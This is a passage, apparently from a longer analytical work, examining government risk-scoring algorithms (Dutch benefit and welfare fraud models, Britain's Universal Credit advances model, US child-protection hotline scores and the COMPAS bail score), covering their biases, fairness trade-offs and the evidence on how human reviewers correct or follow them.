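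These investigations also revealed the nationality problem. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents, almost all of foreign origin, lost their benefit. The risk model never used second nationality, so the spreadsheet must have served some other purpose. But the complaints led the data protection authority to ask questions. In 2017 the tax authority told it that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that the tax authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete, and the nationality indicator in the model became public.

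The model selected claims from just over 80,000 people, and the state has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the affair. By mid-2021, 19,000 parents had already received compensation of at least €30,000 each. Even if nobody qualified after that, the model selected fewer than three in ten of the recognised victims. That is a rough upper limit on its share of the harm, because some of the victims it selected probably got into trouble by another route.

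Dienst Toeslagen also tested whether officials were harsher with people whom the model had selected. Its staff compared 1,200 of those people's files with 1,200 reviewed for other reasons, such as a high benefit amount. Excluding a group chosen because they were known victims, 146 of 500 parents whose childcare claims the model had selected were recognised victims, against 145 of 500 in the comparison group. The office found no sign of harsher handling. The agency was studying itself, though two outside professors supervised, and its comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The childcare result still seems credible. It means officials handled both groups about equally badly, but it doesn't show whether the model picked the right people.

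After a review, officials could mark a person for special treatment, which sent every later claim or change back to manual review. They did this more often for the childcare claims that the model had selected (233 of 600) than for the others (186 of 600), and they had no firm instructions about when it was appropriate. One high score could therefore lead to years of extra checks, even if the person's later scores were low.

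Officials also had reasons unrelated to software to suspect claimants. The tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, and Amnesty International argues that this encouraged it to take as much as possible whether or not the accusations were right. *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the parliamentary inquiry's report, listed bad choices in making and applying the law first among its conclusions, followed by treating people as fraudsters for small mistakes. It also criticised the model for using weak indicators and not correcting for bias. The Dutch cabinet accepted in its reply that the benefit laws had worked unjustly (Kabinet, 2024).

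The model mainly determined who was checked, and it selected poor and foreign parents more often than others. This was discrimination even when the review went well, because the people checked still waited weeks or months. The law and the officials were mainly responsible for turning a check into financial ruin. A perfectly fair model would have spread the harm more evenly but left that process in place.

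### Redress

The benefits office stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because the model did not meet data protection rules. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, after promising at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By that summer 42,000 people had come forward, and some faced waiting years. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the nationality data, as Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported.

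The case for compensation is less clear for people whom the model selected partly for their nationality but who didn't lose large sums. Amnesty International wanted compensation for the discrimination itself. In December 2024 Dienst Toeslagen still considered it an open question whether people should be paid anything for being selected by the model. The compensation scheme for the wider affair does cover parents harmed in a review that followed their selection. In 2026 officials were still working out who had suffered from another set of tax authority spreadsheets, 14 of which had selected people by nationality.

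### Rotterdam's score and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

Dutch cities run their own welfare payments, and some built their own models. Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and published a reconstruction in 2023. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex and command of Dutch. The journalists scored invented people, changing one fact at a time, and found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise the score. Rotterdam could have run the same tests, but told the journalists it had never checked whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

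Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* follows the development of Smart Check, a model that predicted which new welfare applications deserved investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it investigated. It chose a type of model that shows how each input affects the score, so staff could see why an application was flagged. Smart Check used 15 inputs, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnic background. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, groups them as information about the applicant's address, housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income.

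Leaving out nationality did not make the model neutral. The city learned this by scoring applications from 2021 and 2022 and having experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be false positives than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. But the size and even the direction of the bias depend on how one counts. These are the original model's results:

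| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on foreigners by the first three measures but harder on Dutch citizens by the last, because a flag on a Dutch citizen was more likely to be wrong. Both results can hold because investigators considered a different share of each group's applications worth investigating. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share that needed no investigation, about 53% for Dutch citizens and 40% for foreigners. As long as those shares differ, an imperfect model can't give both groups equal results on every measure.

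The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This seems reasonable, but it relies on investigators' judgements about who needed investigating, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation. If officials had been quicker to see a problem in a foreigner's file, some of the false positives among foreigners would have been counted as correct flags.

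To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the old files had been worth investigating. Giving each of those 60 a weight of 0.83 and each of the other 40 a weight of 1.25 makes the two outcomes count equally. In a Western group with fewer applications worth investigating, raising the weight of those applications and lowering the weight of the rest produces the same balance. The software is then less likely to treat an input as suspicious merely because it is common among non-Western applicants. In tests this almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which nobody had tried to fix.

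For a few months in mid-2023, the city used the reweighted model on all new applications. When the model flagged an application, one enforcement officer checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee from another department made the final decision. According to the Algorithm Register, staff also had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

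In the pilot the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was abandoning the model.

Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the applications in the training data had been worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for the real population. A higher threshold might have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, which also makes it harder to fix.

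Before the pilot, the city had also measured bias in how caseworkers chose applications to investigate without the model. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch citizens more often than foreigners. So the reweighted model was biased in the same directions as the caseworkers. This might be a coincidence, or it might reflect how investigators decide whether a case was worth investigating, since their judgements determined what counted as a false positive in both comparisons. The pilot couldn't show whether the model was better or worse than the caseworkers under the same conditions, because the model replaced them for every application. Sending half of the applications to each would have allowed that comparison.

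The register still lists equal treatment, better selection and fewer needless investigations as advantages of Smart Check, though it also notes that the system is out of use. But the city had decided in advance what it would measure, and it stopped when the results were bad. The tests and the pilot took a few years and probably harmed few people, whereas the national model ran for more than six years before anyone properly examined whom it selected.

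### Britain's model and the human decision

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who can't manage until their first payment can ask for an advance, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. The model scored almost a million requests in a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* (2025). The campaign group obtained internal documents on the department's fairness tests of the model.

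These analyses found statistically significant disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness across the advances model and several pilot tools. Big Brother Watch calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias". This may be right, but statistical significance is weak evidence of it. With a million requests, even a tiny difference between groups will be statistically significant, and a real difference in fraud rates would also produce a disparity. The important measure is how many honest people in each group the model flags, but the department has resisted releasing much of the detail and went to court to keep information about the model's data risks secret.

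In Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* (2025), a spokesperson defended the department by saying that staff make all decisions about entitlement and payment and "look at all available evidence".

Some evidence supports this argument. A flag only prompts a closer look, and reviewers do clear people. Even under a very strict law, Dutch officials made no cut to 30 to 40% of the claims that the national model selected. In Amsterdam, investigators identified the false positives that led the city to stop. If British caseworkers recognise most honest claimants, few people will lose an advance because of a bad score.

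Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) lists human review among the insufficient safeguards against discrimination and calls on governments to ban risk profiling in social security. It also cites a Spanish system that rates the danger to victims of domestic violence. Police officers could raise its rating, but a 2014 study found that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. This shows that reviewers can have the power to change an output but rarely use it. It doesn't prove that the officers were careless, since some of the ratings they left unchanged were presumably right.

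The defence has a more basic weakness, because review can reduce the harm without making it more equal. Suppose 100,000 honest people in each of two age groups ask for an advance, and the model flags 2,000 of the younger and 4,000 of the older. If caseworkers clear 90% of those flagged in both groups, 200 younger and 400 older people wrongly lose their advance. Far fewer people are harmed, but older people are still twice as likely to be among them. To make the outcome equal, caseworkers would have to clear 95% of the older people flagged, which they are unlikely to do if they don't know that the model flags older people too often.

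Even if caseworkers judged every flagged claim correctly, a flag that held up payment would still make 4,000 honest older people wait for review, compared with 2,000 honest younger people. People ask for an advance because they need money soon, so for some of them the delay could be nearly as bad as a refusal.

The department could answer much of this by publishing, for each group, how many people the model flagged, how many of those the caseworkers cleared and how long they waited. It ought to have these figures. It justifies its secrecy by saying that disclosure would help people exploit the system. According to Computer Weekly, Amnesty International replies that nobody can change their race or disability to cheat a score. This doesn't fully answer the worry, because a fraudster who knew what else the model used could change those parts of a claim. But a fraudster would learn very little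 from the figures proposed here, and publishing them would show whether the human decision protects one group as well as another.

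## Risk scores at child-protection hotlines

Some of the best evidence that people can correct a machine-learning system comes from American child-protection hotlines. Hotline workers take reports of abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate, and in several counties they see a risk score first. They know more than the hospital doctors or the Dutch benefits officials did, because they have both the caller's account and the records behind the score. When a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed workers the wrong scores, they often acted as if they had seen the right ones. It is much less clear whether they can correct a score that works as its designers intended.

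### How a report gets its score

Allegheny County has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. It must investigate every report of what state law defines as abuse, but it can choose whether to investigate other reports, which mostly concern neglect. These discretionary reports made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

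Before August 2016, the workers who make this choice, known as screeners, relied on their own judgement. They could look up a family in the county's databases, but *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that screeners had little guidance on how to use what they found and almost never learned what happened to the families afterwards. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here seems to mean the score that the county's software would have given. If so, the figures show that screeners disagreed with the software, but don't prove that the screeners were wrong.

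That month the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its developers had trained it on nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014. The inputs cover everyone connected with a report, including parents, siblings and the alleged perpetrator. They include ages, earlier contact with child protection, welfare benefits, criminal and juvenile justice records, mental illness and addiction, but not race.

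The first version predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from home and whether someone would report the child again. For each outcome, the software divided the predicted probabilities into 20 equal bands, scored from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). The screener saw only the highest score of any child on the report.

Suppose a teacher reports that nine-year-old Leo keeps coming to school hungry. Leo scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and his sister Tess scores 18 and 14. The screener sees the highest of these scores, 18. Because it is a removal score of at least 18, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it. If the 18 had been Tess's score for another report, the screener would have seen the same number without the mandatory label.

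The county later dropped the second target, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, such as repeated reports from a hostile neighbour. The county also changed the display. By 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 brought up a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of the number, and the report went to an investigator unless a supervisor intervened. A score of 12 or less with no child under seven brought up a low-risk notice that recommended dismissal. Investigators never see the score, so their findings are a useful check on it.

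### The charge of discrimination

Critics say the tool disadvantages Black, poor and disabled families. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR 2019) calls it "poverty profiling", a term from the writer Virginia Eubanks, and says such models have enormously high false-positive rates.

To see how poverty could raise a score, suppose Nora and Jill both had treatment for depression a few years ago. Nora went to a county clinic and received food benefits while she was off work. Jill paid a private therapist and lived on her savings, so the county has a long file on Nora and nothing on Jill. If someone reports both women for the same thing, Nora will probably get the higher score, even if their children are equally safe.

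The same example shows how a tool that uses behavioural health records could disadvantage people with a mental illness. The US Justice Department has scrutinised the tool, according to an Associated Press story cited in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024).

Black people make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's population, but about half of the discretionary reports involve a Black child. The argument about race is partly about training the software to predict removal, because officials and judges decide when to remove a child and may do so more readily for some families than for others. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan, where a report about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care than one about a White child with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Allegheny County's officials behaved similarly, software trained on their decisions would overrate the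 danger to Black children, much as the hospital score underrated Black patients' illnesses.

The county replies that screeners and supervisors make every decision and that the evidence shows that the tool narrows racial gaps. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that two researchers analysed the tool's ethics before the launch and that others independently evaluated it afterwards. The county also points out that the usual alternative is a checklist, which is subjective and easy to fill in wrongly. In California, researchers compared a similar model with such a checklist. Of the children the model rated riskiest, 74.9% went into foster care, against 50.3% of an equally large group the checklist rated riskiest.

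This is good evidence that the model predicts foster care placement better than the checklist does, but it won't satisfy critics who think placement is a biased measure of danger.

### Wrong scores by accident

For a time after the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros instead of some real values. A family with four earlier investigations might appear to have had none, and its score would usually be too low. Some inputs also changed later for ordinary reasons, such as the county identifying a different adult as the perpetrator.

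De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the risk scores for August 2016 to December 2017 and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. They excluded reports on which screeners had no choice, which left 11,802. Most of the scores screeners saw were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to show how screeners responded to incorrect scores.

Screeners and supervisors investigated 66% of the reports that the tool labeled mandatory. They investigated 57% of the reports that it labeled mandatory by mistake.

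This is a modest difference. The 66% includes the mistakes, so the figure for correct labels must have been a little higher, about 68% if a fifth of the labels were mistakes. In that case, workers would have overridden 43% of the wrong labels and 32% of the right ones. Overriding at those rates reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 42% of the time. But this calculation is too harsh on the workers, because a score correctly calculated from a family's history can still recommend a needless investigation, and some of the labels they overrode may have been of this kind.

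Hotline staff did much better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. A report that should have been labeled mandatory was as likely to be investigated as one that had the label, even when its displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners therefore avoided many errors of omission. They were less successful with errors of commission, since there was little sign that they corrected for inflated scores outside the highest band.

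Screeners apparently used the tool's score without relying on it completely. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the reports that warranted a mandatory label, up from 58% before, while the overall share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45%.

### Why screeners could catch these errors

Screeners had the caller's account and the original records. A screener who looked up the family with four earlier investigations would find all four, whatever the score was. Even if she didn't realise anything was wrong with the software, a decision based on the family's file would tend to agree with the correct score, because that score came from the same file.

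Human review protects against faulty scores only if screeners form their own view. The screeners De-Arteaga and colleagues studied had learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* finds that less experienced hotline workers follow the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions without it. If that pattern holds, a county could gradually lose this protection as experienced staff leave.

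It is unclear whether showing screeners more about the score would help. The tool displayed only a number. If it had listed the inputs, someone might have noticed the zeros and reported them. But screeners might also have trusted the list, stopped opening the files, and missed more of the errors.

We can learn little from the glitch about faults built into the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have shown without the glitch. If the tool is biased against poor families when it works normally, the biased scores still count as correct. A screener would also find this bias harder to notice. When she opens Nora's file, she finds the depression and the benefits that raised Nora's score, so the score seems justified. To see the problem, she would need to know about Jill's therapist, and the county has no record of him.

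Screeners can still decide that the tool gives some facts too much weight. One worker checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). She considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. If old convictions are more common in Black families' files, ignoring them would narrow the racial gap even if she never thought about race.

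### Racial gaps with and without discretion

To find out how much such judgements mattered, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared screeners' decisions with those of an imaginary county that followed the tool alone. They first put the gap between Black and White children at 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 points for workers using it. The county then told them about problems in the data and sent a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran everything and got these figures:

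| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The imaginary county investigates every child whom the tool rates as high risk, about 59% of the Black and White children together, while workers using the tool investigated about 47%. The county's lower threshold could therefore explain part of the difference between its racial gap and the workers', but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. If the county had investigated only the mandatory reports, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children. That gap of 11.7 points is still wider than the workers' gap, even though far fewer children of either race would have been investigated.

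The workers prevented the tool from widening the gap, but the gap that existed before the tool fell by less than a point. A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement, since it could mean that workers left some Black children in danger. These data don't show whether it was one. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the second it was less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from these data which was better. They also object to the accuracy measure because it is based on how well workers predict the tool's targets, which isn't what the workers are trying to do.

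Some screeners felt they had less freedom than the county's description suggests. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that some told interviewers they felt pressured to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it. Screeners knew so little about how the tool worked that some reran it with slightly different data to see what would change the score.

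Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards. Among reports with similar allegations, children and scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and narrowed by 3.1 points.

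Most of the improvement was among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap narrowed by 6 points, or 65%. This makes sense if screeners had been more lenient with high-risk White families, because the default to investigate applies to everyone. The published estimate of 65% is smaller than the 83% reduction the county was citing for these reports in 2024, which came from an earlier version of the research.

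Cheng and colleagues credit discretion with narrowing the gap, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit a rule that limits discretion. These findings are compatible because workers can be fairer than the tool alone, and a default can still restrain the workers who differ most in how they treat Black and White families. Among 29 screeners who handled enough reports both before and after the launch, the racial gap varied less from screener to screener after the launch.

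Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract with the county and still work with it. They disclose this and their interests in a data analytics consulting company. The largest estimates are based on many reports and hold up under several methods, so the connection isn't a reason to dismiss them. Independent researchers should still repeat the work.

Some of the other estimates are weaker. The overall gap narrowed sharply in the launch year and then widened again by a smaller amount, though the reduction lasted among the highest-risk reports. The researchers also estimate that the gap in removals within three months of a report fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. Their comparison group was abuse reports, which the tool doesn't affect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change.

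Screeners' decisions seem to have improved for both races. Cases in which screeners dismissed a report and the child entered foster care within six months fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both. However, more of the highest-risk families went through an investigation that didn't lead to foster care. Whether that is harmful depends on whether those investigations helped the families in other ways.

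### A trial that counted injuries

Before-and-after comparisons can mix a tool's effects with those of other changes, so it helps to randomize which families' scores are shown. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, did this in a Colorado county that Allegheny's officials identify as Larimer County. The trial enrolled 4,681 children on 2,832 reports from November 2020 to March 2022. Each household kept its assignment if reported again.

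The score in Larimer predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, mostly from the household's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation. It was a fairly good predictor, in that a child who was later removed had a higher score than one who wasn't about 76% of the time. But only 48% of children with the top score of 20 were removed within two years, so just over half of them would be false positives if the score were treated as a forecast of removal.

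Teams of about five workers heard the allegation, looked at the score and talked until they agreed. They did not have to act on any score. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records, a major strength because neither the tool nor the child-protection workers produced them. Children in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, but this estimate is imprecise (*p* = 0.068; 95% confidence interval from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase). An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had named the six outcomes in advance but hadn't said how they would combine them. All six moved in the right direction, so the tool probably helped, but the size of the benefit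 is uncertain.

When teams could see the scores, they investigated different families, but not more families overall or more with high scores. Investigators found an injury 6% of the time when scores were hidden, and were 5 percentage points more likely to find one when scores were visible. Children whom the teams chose not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm when scores were visible.

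Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. The teams' notes provide some support, since they more often mentioned siblings or custody, and used words such as "new" and "prior", when the score was visible. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. If this explanation is right, a team that simply followed the score would have lost much of the benefit.

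The trial couldn't directly test what would have happened if the software had decided alone, because the legal grounds for an investigation don't always match a high score. Grimon and Mills estimated it instead. They took the families whose scores were hidden and imagined investigating the 30% with the highest scores, about the same share as the workers investigated. Where the workers had made the same choice, the real outcome was known. Where only the workers had chosen to investigate, the researchers assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm. Where only the software would have flagged the family, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

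The second assumption favors the software. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the software alone, unless visits were assumed to have an implausibly large benefit. The difference was within the margin of error, so the result is weak evidence that full automation would have done worse, but stronger evidence that it wouldn't have done much better. Full automation would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without the score, with no sign that this would have prevented more harm.

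They also considered an Allegheny-style default for top scores. When scores were hidden, children with a score of 20 whom the teams didn't investigate came to almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When scores were visible, the difference was 0.1 standard deviations. A default might have caught some of these children if teams couldn't see the score, but it would have added little once they could. This comparison is also imprecise (*p* = 0.070).

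The trial provides less evidence about race than the Allegheny research, because only about 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar risk. The rates were about equal with the score. Some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the true effect could be much smaller.

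Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool, and the centre supplied the scores and the random assignments. Neither Grimon nor Mills is among the tool's named developers. A coding error at the centre made the odds of assignment depend on the number of siblings for a small group of families, and the researchers corrected for this. The main result seems less vulnerable to the developers' involvement than a result based on the agency's own decisions, because it relies on statewide hospital records, which a developer would find hard to influence.

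### Results from other counties

A trial in Northampton County gave the score to supervisors deciding which cases needed closer attention. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) followed 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Access to the score led to more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps.

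In Larimer, workers improved without giving more attention to high-scoring children, whereas in Northampton they acted more on high scores. These tools therefore probably don't all help in the same way. The Northampton result is also harder to interpret, because moving a child to foster care changes which adults see the child and might report a concern, so later reports could fall without an equal fall in injuries.

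The effects were smaller in a large western county where, for technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared the morning and afternoon meetings using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Morning teams investigated fewer low-risk families and put more of the others on a less intrusive track. Nothing changed for higher-risk families, and the effects faded with time. Vaithianathan develops such tools, and it is to her credit that she reported such modest effects.

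Douglas County, also in Colorado, ran a trial that the pandemic disrupted. According to Grimon and Mills, it found a small reduction in the time teams spent on each case and some change in investigation rates, but the trial was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes. Families who were reported again could also switch between having a visible and a hidden score, which makes long-term effects harder to measure.

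The county let researchers record the teams' meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed the recorded discussions of 207 reports, some of them with scores. None of the researchers had helped to develop the tool. They found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 made a team reconsider a child's unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to forward an allegation of sexual abuse that it had been about to drop.

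Workers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". When a high or low score differed from their own judgment, they looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong, such as that it put too much weight on the past or didn't account for help a family was already getting. These objections were often reasonable, since the tool used old records and the workers had the new report. But workers sometimes guessed wrongly about how the tool worked. Some thought parents' criminal records raised the score, when the tool didn't use them.

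The score may have mattered so little partly because of when teams looked at it. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to reach an initial decision before seeing the score, whereas in Larimer they looked at it first and then deliberated. Deciding first should protect people from automation bias, but it also gives them a decision to defend. No trial has compared the two orders, and the recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, when workers knew little about it. The workers also knew that researchers were watching.

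Workers never questioned a score that agreed with them. If a team wanted to dismiss a report and saw a low score, it took the score as confirmation. But the score and the team's judgement relied partly on the same history, so the score was not independent confirmation. A family with no record would get a low score because the county had no information about it, and a team that already thought the report was minor could mistake this lack of information for evidence that the child was safe.

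## Risk scores for defendants and the judges who may overrule them

Hotline workers who caught wrong scores could read the family's records and had a caller's account that the software lacked. A bail judge often has only a written report and a few minutes. Courts give judges risk scores on the understanding that a judge can overrule a bad one. In the most detailed study of how judges use this power, about 90% of them did worse than the score alone would have, and about 10% did better.

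### What a judge receives

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. Some defendants leave on a promise to return, some must check in with an officer, and some must pay bail or stay in jail. A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new offense. A sentencing score estimates the chance that a defendant will commit another crime after the sentence, often over several years.

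*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the risk scores and recommendations that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city saw between 2016 and 2020. The software gave points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and probation status. It turned the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The software recommended detention when the new-arrest score was 6, which was about 16% of cases. It recommended release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins.

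The report also listed facts that the score left out, including race, sex, the details of the charge, whether the defendant had a home or a telephone, and any warning from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video link from the jail and tended to last less than five minutes. They could override the recommendation, but the law allowed them to consider only factors relevant to the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest.

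### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score that judges use in decisions about release, treatment and prison. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Police arrested 61% of the people whom COMPAS had rated as likely to reoffend. The errors differed sharply by race:

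| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rated medium or high risk among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share rated low risk among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

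Northpointe, the score's maker and now part of equivant, reanalysed the data and rejected the charge of bias. The company's *Response to ProPublica* defends the score as having "predictive parity", meaning that a higher-risk label is right equally often for Black and White defendants. ProPublica agreed that the labels were right about 60% of the time for both groups, but replied that the score looks very different to the people it wrongly labels as future criminals.

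Both sides had their figures right. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but harmless | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

Flagged defendants are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a defendant who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. The score also flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, 60%. The false positive rates differ only because the groups' overall reoffending rates differ.

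In general, let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, and *v* the share of flags that are right. Among *N* people there are *Npt* correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, and *N*(1 − *p*) people are harmless, so the share of harmless people flagged is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *v* and *t* are the same in two groups but *p* is not, the share of harmless people who are flagged has to differ. A court could give group A a higher threshold, so that the score flagged only 20 people there, of whom perhaps 15 would reoffend. The score would then flag 10% of harmless people in each group. But a flag would be right 75% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, and the score would miss 70% of the reoffenders in A, compared with 40% in B. The same constraint affected Amsterdam's welfare model.

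A judge who reviews one defendant at a time can't do much about this. Each flag she sees has a 60% chance of being right, whichever group the defendant belongs to, and she can't see the other 199 results in the file. As with Britain's benefit flags, clearing the same share of wrong flags in both groups would spare many people but leave the ratio at four to one. To bring group A down to the 10% that group B started with, she would have to clear 15 of A's 20 wrong flags and none of B's. She could do that only with unusually good information about A's members, or by demanding more evidence to detain them than to detain equally risky members of B. Whoever sets the threshold should probably make that choice openly, rather than leave it to individual judges.

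*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its dataset relative to everyone else. Correcting the error lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because the first is calculated only from non-reoffenders and the second only from reoffenders, so the correction does not undermine ProPublica's main complaint. But the proportion of reoffenders affects how often each label is right, so higher-risk labels were right less often than both sides had assumed, and low-risk labels more often. Overall accuracy stays about the same.

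"Reoffend" here means "get arrested". If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference in *p* comes from policing rather than crime. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both races while overstating the danger from Black defendants, just as the hospital's cost score predicted spending well while understating Black patients' illness. The COMPAS figures can't show how much of the difference comes from policing.

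### Kentucky: adding a recommendation to a score

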